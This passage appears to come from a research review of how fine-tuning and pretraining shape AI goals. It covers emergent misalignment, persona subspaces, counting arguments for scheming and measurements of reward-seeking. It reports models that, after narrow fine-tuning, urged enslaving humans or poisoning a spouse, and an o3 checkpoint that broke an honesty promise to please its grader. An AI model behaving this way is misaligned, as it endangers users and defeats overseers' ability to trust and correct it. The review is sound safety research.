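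In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added refusals and explanations of why harmful content is harmful to the pretraining of models with 1.7 billion weights. They varied when these additions began and gave every model the same later training. With ordinary text generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave safer models than starting at the beginning, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. Models that started later also saw less safety text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

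### Matching models that respond differently to more training

Two models can also behave alike after fine-tuning but respond differently to more training, like the earlier two-layer networks that computed the same function but divided it differently between their layers.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a similar effect in language models with about a billion weights. They continued pretraining six copies of one partly pretrained model, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They then fine-tuned all six copies in the same way to refuse harmful requests. The copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

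The two versions behaved differently after further training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for general helpfulness, lowered the rate of refusing harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the version whose earlier training ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version whose earlier training ended with safety-related text. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both versions learned the arithmetic equally well. These figures are averages over three seeds.

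The arithmetic rewards did not penalize refusal, but refusal still became less common. Training on new data can change a network's behavior even where the data don't constrain it, because the same weights serve many purposes. Pretraining affected how much refusal changed.

The order of the text also mattered. When Lu and colleagues used both safety text and filtered web text, models lost about 21 points of refusal if the safety text came last and 36 if it came first. The benefit shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of all pretraining:

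| Share of earlier pretraining | Refusal preserved by safety text |
|---|---|
| 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The safety text mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse. Models trained on it also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful their outputs were.

### When fine-tuning data settle the choice

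Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a task where two motives fit the fine-tuning data equally well. A model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of rules that never mentions cost. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on as much text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples where the two motives lead to the same choice.

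When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning data was consistent with either motive, so each model's earlier training text determined which one it followed.

Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive reduced Charter-following from 90% to 13% in the first model and choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46% in the second. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, but they were the only examples that distinguished the motives, much like an added example (1, −2) in the two-weight model.

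Midtraining also only partly filled gaps in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the remaining two, midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. Baines and colleagues also invented a dialect of Python and demonstrated half its rules in fine-tuning. The models then used the other half less than before, perhaps because they learned from examples that never included them.

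Most of these results come from one seed per condition, but they show that a preference can weaken even when the new data don't contradict it. The size of the effect also depended on the training method. In a different Gemma model, midtraining on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous task, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, but still chose the cheapest crew.

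## Language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects that its new examples never mention. In the best-known case, discovered by accident, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The examples did not point out the flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

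### The rates and the control

The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. After fine-tuning, 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) explains that another language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

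Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Across 8 open-weight models and 13 datasets, they also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

Betley and colleagues' most informative control kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared after fine-tuning on this version, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it, and the stated reason for the flaws matters. The amount of data mattered too, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

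The fine-tuned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Both results show that it had not simply lost its safety training.

### Numbers, advice and old bird names

Models fine-tuned on other narrow data also gave malicious answers. Betley and colleagues used lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time and were more coherent than the ones trained on code.

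Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly even when the data are harmless. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a 19th-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

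In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding ordinary examples could make the effect much stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 600 examples in which a request preceded by the name Michael was answered with an outdated bird name. When they asked it general questions under the name Michael, 8.1% of its answers showed the 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 training examples with other user names and current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names. The judge was lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.

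In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users named Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

Their explanation is a regression with one weight for the task and one for the name. The 5,000 examples always contain both features, so they determine only the sum of the two weights, and the difference between them is a flat direction. A penalty on large weights then decides between the features. Let t be the weight on the task, m the weight on the name and n the number of added examples. Training minimizes

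5,000(1 − t − m)² + nt² + 50t² + 1,500m²

The last two terms are the penalty. It is smaller for the task because the task is a much larger feature than a single name and therefore needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The constants 50 and 1,500 are Clarke and colleagues' illustrative choices. The solutions are:

| Added examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
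| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only m affects it. Without the added examples, the student links German to continuing lists of numbers, where German has no visible effect. The added examples rule out that solution, so the difference must come from the name.

The optimizer, which the regression leaves out, also affected the results. Clarke and colleagues repeated the German experiment on another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, using plain SGD instead of AdamW, and the model never answered Michael in German. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the bird names with SGD, it adopted the 19th-century persona, but it did so for every user name.

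### Do narrow and broad solutions have equal loss?

A model could fit a set of bad medical advice by becoming harmful only on medical questions or by becoming harmful in general. Suppose its harmfulness is 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others, where g is a weight shared by every subject and m is specific to medicine. If fitting the data requires a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions, the broad solution g = 1/3, m = 0 and the narrow solution g = 0, m = 1 both fit perfectly and lie on the same flat line. The narrow solution is three times as far from zero. Gradient descent from zero ends at g = 0.3, m = 0.1, where harmfulness on all other questions is 0.9.

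The two solutions can thus have equal loss at the end of training while the broad one has lower loss along the way. A change of length 1/3 is enough to reach the broad solution, but a change of the same length in m alone leaves an error of 2/3. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in real models and, according to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the broad one is more stable and has lower loss. If that remains true once training has converged, the loss itself is enough to explain the preference for broad misalignment. If it is true only when the solutions are compared at the same amount of weight change, the preference comes from how training moves through weight space.

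In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for training runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned. In most of their combinations of model and data, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the abstract). None gave clearly better alignment at similar or lower loss.

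To measure this, they compared every pair of runs in which the one with lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test questions | Largest gap | Correlation between training loss and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from Betley and colleagues | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| 200 general questions | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| 320 questions about harmful subjects | 1.5 | 0.84 |

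The gap of 16.1 is probably mostly noise, because the gaps on the other two sets were also large when Zhang and colleagues used only 24 questions from them. With a correlation of 0.51, the loss explains only about a quarter of the variation between runs on general questions, but the alignment scores there differed too little for this to matter much.

However, the search only covered runs that used LoRA to fine-tune one model on one dataset. Runs with the same peak learning rate had similar loss curves, at least by the end of training. The average alignment score on the 320 harmful questions was only 18, which left little room for a run to score much lower. The study shows that changing the learning schedule doesn't easily lead to a narrow solution, but it doesn't rule out one with equal loss.

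Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied more of the training settings, including weight decay, learning rate, training time and the amount of data, in five models from four families. They measured how often each model gave unsafe answers on the training subject and on other subjects. After a transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, the two rates fell close to a straight line for each pair of subjects:

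z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across models and settings. Changing the weight decay or learning rate mostly moved a model along this line. A setting that reduced unsafe advice on other subjects did so mainly by reducing it on the training subject as well.

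Training only three late layers did change the slope. For the same pair of subjects, β was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If both lines had α = −1, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 42% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. So the narrow behavior doesn't determine how far the harm spreads. But they compared models by rate of misbehavior, and models with equal rates may have different training losses. Excessive flattery spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained.

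Earlier fine-tuning can also make a trained behavior spread more widely. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model first without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation) and then with one. The first stage made behavior learned in the second stage spread more widely beyond its training prompt. It also brought the model's internal representation of the prompted persona closer to that of its default persona.

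### Where the misalignment appears

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions normally. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could predict which questions would get misaligned answers by examining the model before narrow fine-tuning. For each test question, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads the text, and measured their size along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in later alignment scores across held-out questions. Activations from the pretrained model and from its instruction-tuned version both had predictive value, so part of the pattern comes from pretraining.

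The training data account for some of the rest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the center of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The correlation was computed on averages of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt is less predictable than this figure suggests.

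They also rewrote datasets in a different format but with the same content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that made the same mistakes. This cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. The test questions were all ordinary chat, which is closer to advice than to code. But rewriting the insecure code as advice lowered the rate too, so similarity to the test format can't be the whole explanation.

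### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf's July 2026 study tested whether broad misalignment uses something that a model already contains. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write neutral answers to questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, then fed each answer back to it twice. One system prompt described the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations came from the prompt's description of the writer.

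For each subject, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. These subspaces overlapped by 51% on average between subjects, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces. Only about 18% of the part they shared lay within the corresponding subspace for writing style, so the overlap reflected more than a difference in tone.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from the activations in three middle layers at every step. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added its leading direction to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning:

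| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, direction added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added | 0.0% |

Removing the subspace also eliminated the behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model gave reckless financial advice in 90% of the relevant answers after ordinary fine-tuning, and in none after fine-tuning without the subspace. The intervention therefore didn't produce a narrowly misaligned model. It may have removed the model's ability to act as any kind of bad adviser, but the test can't confirm this, because the rates of reckless financial advice and broader misalignment come from the same alignment score. Anything that raises the score on all subjects lowers both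 rates.

The timing of the removal mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model only while it answered questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either the finished model also produces the behavior in other ways, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention. Preventing weight updates along the subspace during training made no difference, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%. Other weight changes were evidently enough to produce the same behavior.

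All these results come from one model of one size, fine-tuned with LoRA. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether the subspace came from pretraining or from later training. Nadaf cites work in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear in other open-weight models. Nadaf also cites work in which pushing activations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of removing that direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

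### What the curvature measurement covers

One possible reason misalignment spreads is that the persona can change without affecting the loss. Nadaf looked for such a flat direction and found none, but used different directions and a different loss from those in fine-tuning.

Nadaf extracted eight directions in weight space from the weight changes of three published models that others had misaligned with medical, financial and sports advice. The subspace in the removal experiment is made up of directions in activation space, and nobody has measured how closely the two sets of directions correspond.

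The loss measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved from the original model's on 64 passages of text. It is the behavioral loss from the start of the report, with squared error replaced by a measure of the difference between probabilities.

The loss grew quadratically with step size, with a fitted power of 2.001 along the eight persona directions and 2.002 along eight random ones. A much flatter minimum would have given a power of 4, which the fitting procedure recovered from artificial data. The total curvature along the persona directions was 6.92 times that along the random ones, so changing the weights in these directions affects the model's predictions on general text more than a random change of the same size.

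None of this determines the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (1, −1) and the reference text contains the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −2). Its behavioral loss has a curvature of 5 along (1, −2), but if the fine-tuning data contain only (2, 1), the fine-tuning loss has zero curvature in that direction. Similarly, changing a model's persona may alter its predictions on general text but hardly affect how well it fits a set of bad financial advice. To settle the question, one would have to measure the fine-tuning loss along these directions, near the weights where fine-tuning ends.

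The high curvature may not be specific to personas either. Nadaf chose directions along which fine-tuning had moved the weights, and fine-tuning may generally move weights that have a large effect on the output. Directions from harmless fine-tuning would be a better comparison than random ones, but Nadaf did not test any.

### Inference about the author or overlapping gradients

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why the misalignment spreads. The first is that bad advice is evidence about who is writing. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many authors, and people who give reckless advice on one subject are more likely to do so on others. Fine-tuning then shifts the model's estimate of the author, which affects its answers on every subject. The second is that each gradient step toward bad advice also changes weights that other behavior depends on, and the broad misalignment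 is a side effect.

The security-course control is the best evidence for the first explanation. A teacher's request explains the flawed code without implying a malicious author, and it removed most of the effect in GPT-4o. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting, where the training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked.

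But the control did not work in Nadaf's own runs. There, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Nadaf therefore relied on a finer measure, how closely the first training step points in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely relative to acceptable ones:

| Data used for the first step | Cosine with the harmful direction |
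|---|---|
| Insecure code for teaching | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code matched with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |

Giving the same code a harmless purpose lowered the figure slightly, as expected if this first push is a response to signs of a bad author. But ordinary chat scored higher than insecure code, so most of the push must have another cause.

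Reddy and colleagues give more direct evidence of overlapping gradients. In two models already misaligned by insecure code, they compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' own harmful answers on other subjects. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient is more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model. Since both models were already misaligned, these figures don't show that the overlap caused the misalignment.

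Nadaf concludes that the evidence favors inference about the author, partly because the persona subspace exists before fine-tuning. That argument is weaker than it looks, because gradients can also overlap before fine-tuning begins. Inference about the author and gradient overlap may also be the same process. If answers on many subjects depend on a shared representation of the author, then gradients from bad financial advice and from harmful answers elsewhere will overlap because both act through that representation.

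Nadaf also argues that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects had a larger effect than expected from the effect of each subject alone. The extra effect was about a tenth of the total increase in the probability of harmful answers, and it reversed when the measure also included the probability of acceptable answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and 15.4% on average with one, but this difference could be due to chance. One pair of subjects reached 41.0%.

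Li and colleagues argue that a single evil persona does not explain the misalignment. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness of a model's answers consistently faded with distance from the fine-tuning data, but it did not consistently fade when they instructed a model to be evil. For each kind of training data, they also computed the direction in activation space that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

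Nadaf found that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on advice, where Li and colleagues also found agreement. A shared persona may therefore explain how misalignment spreads from one kind of advice to another better than it explains the original result with code. In Clarke and colleagues' bird experiment, the model adopted its 19th-century persona for Michael and not for other users, which suggests that what a model infers about the author can depend on the context. The contrast between training examples helps determine which part of the context that inference depends on.

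## Whether the learned goal is arbitrary given the training loss

When several goals fit the training data, people often call the one a network learns random. The word can stand for four different claims:

- **Seed dependence:** two runs that differ only in their random choices learn different goals.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can tell from the training setup which goal the network will learn.
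- **Uninformative complexity:** complexity measured on the training loss, such as the learning coefficient, doesn't predict the goal.
- **Equal likelihood:** every goal that fits the data has the same chance.

We can separate these claims using the two-weight model, with its prediction for (1, −2) standing in for the goal. Suppose every run starts at (0, 0) and uses gradient descent. All the solutions on the line have the same learning coefficient, 1/2, so complexity doesn't favor any of them. But every run ends at (2, 1) and predicts 0. The result therefore doesn't depend on the seed, we can calculate it in advance, and the other solutions have zero probability.

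With random starting weights, the prediction depends on the seed, but it can be calculated exactly from the initial value of w₁ − 2w₂. Outcomes that vary with the seed need not be equally likely. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one clearly preferred the white gem. A result can also recur reliably even if nobody predicted it, as with emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by accident.

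*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 contest to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. The organizers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioral tendencies, then measured the effect on all 24. Entrants submitted theories or numerical predictions before seeing the results. The score was a rank correlation, with a maximum of 0.85. The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 if its blank cells were ignored and 0.28 if they counted as predictions of no effect. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. The theories did better than chance but missed most of the pattern, though better theories might predict more of it.

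### The odds between two solutions

Singular learning theory gives complexity a precise role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), a probability density over weight settings before any data. After n training examples, it multiplies the density at w by exp(−nℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is the average loss. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A region U of weight space then has the total weight

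Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

and the odds between two regions are the ratio of their totals.

Let U be a small ball around a solution u, and let V(ε) be the low-loss volume from the definition of the learning coefficient λ, now weighted by the prior. In the simplest cases, it is close to Cε^λ for small ε, where C is a constant. Grouping the weights by their excess loss gives

Z(U) ≈ exp(−nℓ(u)) ∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ C Γ(λ + 1) exp(−nℓ(u)) n^(−λ)

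The gamma function Γ(λ + 1) doesn't depend on n. Roughly speaking, only weights with an excess loss below about 1/n still count, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking logarithms and subtracting the same expression for a second solution v gives

log odds of u over v ≈ n[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] log n + constant

This derivation ignores random variation in the training sample. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the general result, in which the remaining terms are of order log log n.

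Suppose u is simpler, with a coefficient lower by 10, but has a loss higher by 0.01 per example. The two main terms are then:

| Examples | Loss term | Complexity term | Log odds of the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | +69 | +59 |
| 9,118 | −91 | +91 | 0 |
| 20,000 | −200 | +99 | −101 |

The simpler solution is favored until n/log n reaches 10/0.01 = 1,000. If the two losses are equal, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. In that case, a difference of 1 in the coefficient favors it by a factor of about 1,000 after 1,000 examples and about a million after a million examples.

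### When loss and complexity both tie

If the two solutions have the same loss and the same learning coefficient, both main terms vanish, leaving only the terms the formula groups into a constant. Those terms depend on the prior and on finer details of the volume around each solution.

In the two-weight model, the solutions are (2, 1) + a(1, −2), and their squared distance from zero is 5 + 5a². If the prior is Gaussian with variance 1 for each weight, the density at each solution is proportional to exp(−5a²/2), so the solution with a = 0 is about 12 times as probable as the one with a = 1. With enough copies of the training example, a follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/5, and the prediction for (1, −2) has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Further copies narrow the low-loss strip around the line but don't change the relative probabilities of the solutions on it.

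The width of the low-loss strip can matter too. If the model stores its weights as squares, w₁ = u² and w₂ = v², the curvature across the solution curve is 20 + 8w₁. The strip is therefore about 1.4 times as wide at w = (0, 5) as at (2.5, 0), although λ is still 1/2 at both points. A uniform prior over u and v would give more weight to the wider part by that factor, no matter how much data of this kind there was.

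Even for a Bayesian learner, some solutions can be more likely than others when all have equal loss and equal complexity, because the probabilities also depend on the prior and on volume terms that λ doesn't measure.

### From the posterior to a training run

Training doesn't sample from this Bayesian distribution, though in the two-weight model it can come close. If the starting weights follow the Gaussian prior, gradient descent ends with exactly the distribution of predictions just described. Sign descent from the same starting weights gives an average prediction of −5/3 instead of 0. If all the gradient descent runs start at (0, 0), they all end with the same prediction. The posterior is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the prior, the model and the data.

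Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. They suggest that SGD's preference after a number of steps may resemble the Bayesian preference after a number of examples. As evidence, they cite work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one.

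Reinforcement learning can follow a similar order. In a gridworld experiment, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* found that regret fell in sudden drops while the learning coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. In both experiments, the networks became more complex as their performance improved, so the results don't show which solution training reaches when performance is equal. In one of the small models described earlier, SGD stopped short of the solution that the theory favors.

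### Counting arguments for arbitrary goals

The best-known arguments that learned goals could be almost anything concern scheming, where an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith sets out one of these, a counting argument, in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to perform well until training ends. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, in which there are so many ways to be a schemer that the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

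In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger similarly argued that if training favors simple models, the large number of possible long-term goals still matters, because a schemer can have whichever goal is simplest to represent.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Modular addition strongly supports this objection. A network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 59 has 2,089 sums left to answer. All 59^2089 (about 10^3,699) ways of answering them fit the training data, but only one is correct. If all were equally likely, a network would get about one unseen sum in 59 right, but with suitable training, networks get nearly all of them right.

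This defeats any argument that counts every function that fits equally. One can instead count weight settings, since simple functions usually take up far more of weight space than complicated ones, but the result then depends on how the model stores its weights. In the two-weight model, solutions with w₁ above 2 predict a positive number for (1, −2). Among solutions with w₁ between 0 and 4, these make up half if we count evenly by w₁, but only 29% if the model stores w₁ as u² and we count evenly by u.

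A counting argument about weight space is therefore a claim about volumes, and nobody has measured how much of a large model's low-loss region produces schemers. Belrose and Pope's reply doesn't show that the share is small either. Their analogy shows that training strongly favors some solutions, but a simple goal isn't necessarily the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) also treat the inductive biases of pretraining and safety training as important for judging how likely deception is.

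### Regular results that nobody intended

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if developers ran the training twice. Critics of this view have used singular learning theory to argue that many weight settings can fit the data without producing many different behaviors, because most of them may compute similar functions.

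The critics also point to two experimental results. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found continuous low-loss paths between networks from separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that separately trained networks can represent data so similarly that one can reuse another's representations. But low-loss paths don't guarantee similar behavior, since Scimeca and colleagues found such a path between a network that sorts by color and one that sorts by orientation. Networks that represent their training data similarly could also behave differently on inputs where two rules conflict.

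Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that training could reliably produce the wrong goal. Training data contain patterns that people don't notice, and a network may consistently learn those. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found this in image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can change a classifier's answer because it relies on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. The disagreement is then about whether developers can choose data that lead training to favor the solution they want.

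Current language models are some evidence for the critics' view. Developers often train them on ratings from other language models, and the resulting models mostly behave as intended, which would be surprising if training produced arbitrary goals. But ordinary conversations resemble the training data more closely than the situations that worry the pessimists do.

Whether training is chaotic or regular also affects which safety checks could work. If the learned goal depends on the random seed, developers could train several copies with different seeds and look for disagreements. This check would miss an unintended goal that every copy learned, because the copies would agree.

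Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are mainly concerned with regular failures. They argue that human values have many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a heuristic that fits most of the training data could have a much lower learning coefficient than the intended behavior. The formula for the odds implies that training could then favor the heuristic for a time, even if only the intended behavior has the lowest loss. They add that pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision, as developers do to run models on phones, would push further toward simplicity.

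The argument shows that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't include an estimate of the coefficient for an aligned or a misaligned model. If the intended behavior were the simpler one, the same formula would favor it. The closest test so far is Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets, where changes in the coefficients correctly predicted which rule would become more common, but not by how much.

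### Constant answers on distant inputs

Networks behave predictably on some inputs that the training data don't cover. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to a single constant answer. That constant was usually near the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. The best such answer is the average target under squared error and the overall frequency of each label under cross-entropy.

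They traced the effect to the later layers. Training makes each layer respond mainly to a small set of directions, and the signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside that set. These signals shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's constants, which add up to roughly the best single answer to give for every input. The two-weight model has no such constants, and its predictions keep growing along (1, −2) unless a is zero.

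Designers can use this tendency to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. Networks trained this way tend to decline on unfamiliar inputs.

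The pattern failed for adversarial inputs, which people construct to mislead a network. It may also be little help in predicting what a network does when goals conflict. A red square, or a maze with a gem and a line, contains strong versions of familiar features that favor different actions, so the internal signals needn't shrink.

### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

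Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

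To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes:

1. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world where the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority is the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
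3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the models can't simply imitate them. Specifying both preferences is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too. If R is the rate of using style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other doesn't) − logit R(other wants f, grader doesn't)

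where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

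| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The two versions came from the same run, so a difference in seeds doesn't explain the change. Graders make mistakes, and whenever a grader rewards something the developers didn't want, a model that follows the grader earns more than one that does what the developers wanted. The change therefore doesn't show that training favored reward-seeking over a goal that earned equal reward, a point Højmark and colleagues also make. Training that explicitly rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect on an open-weight OpenAI model, raising the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

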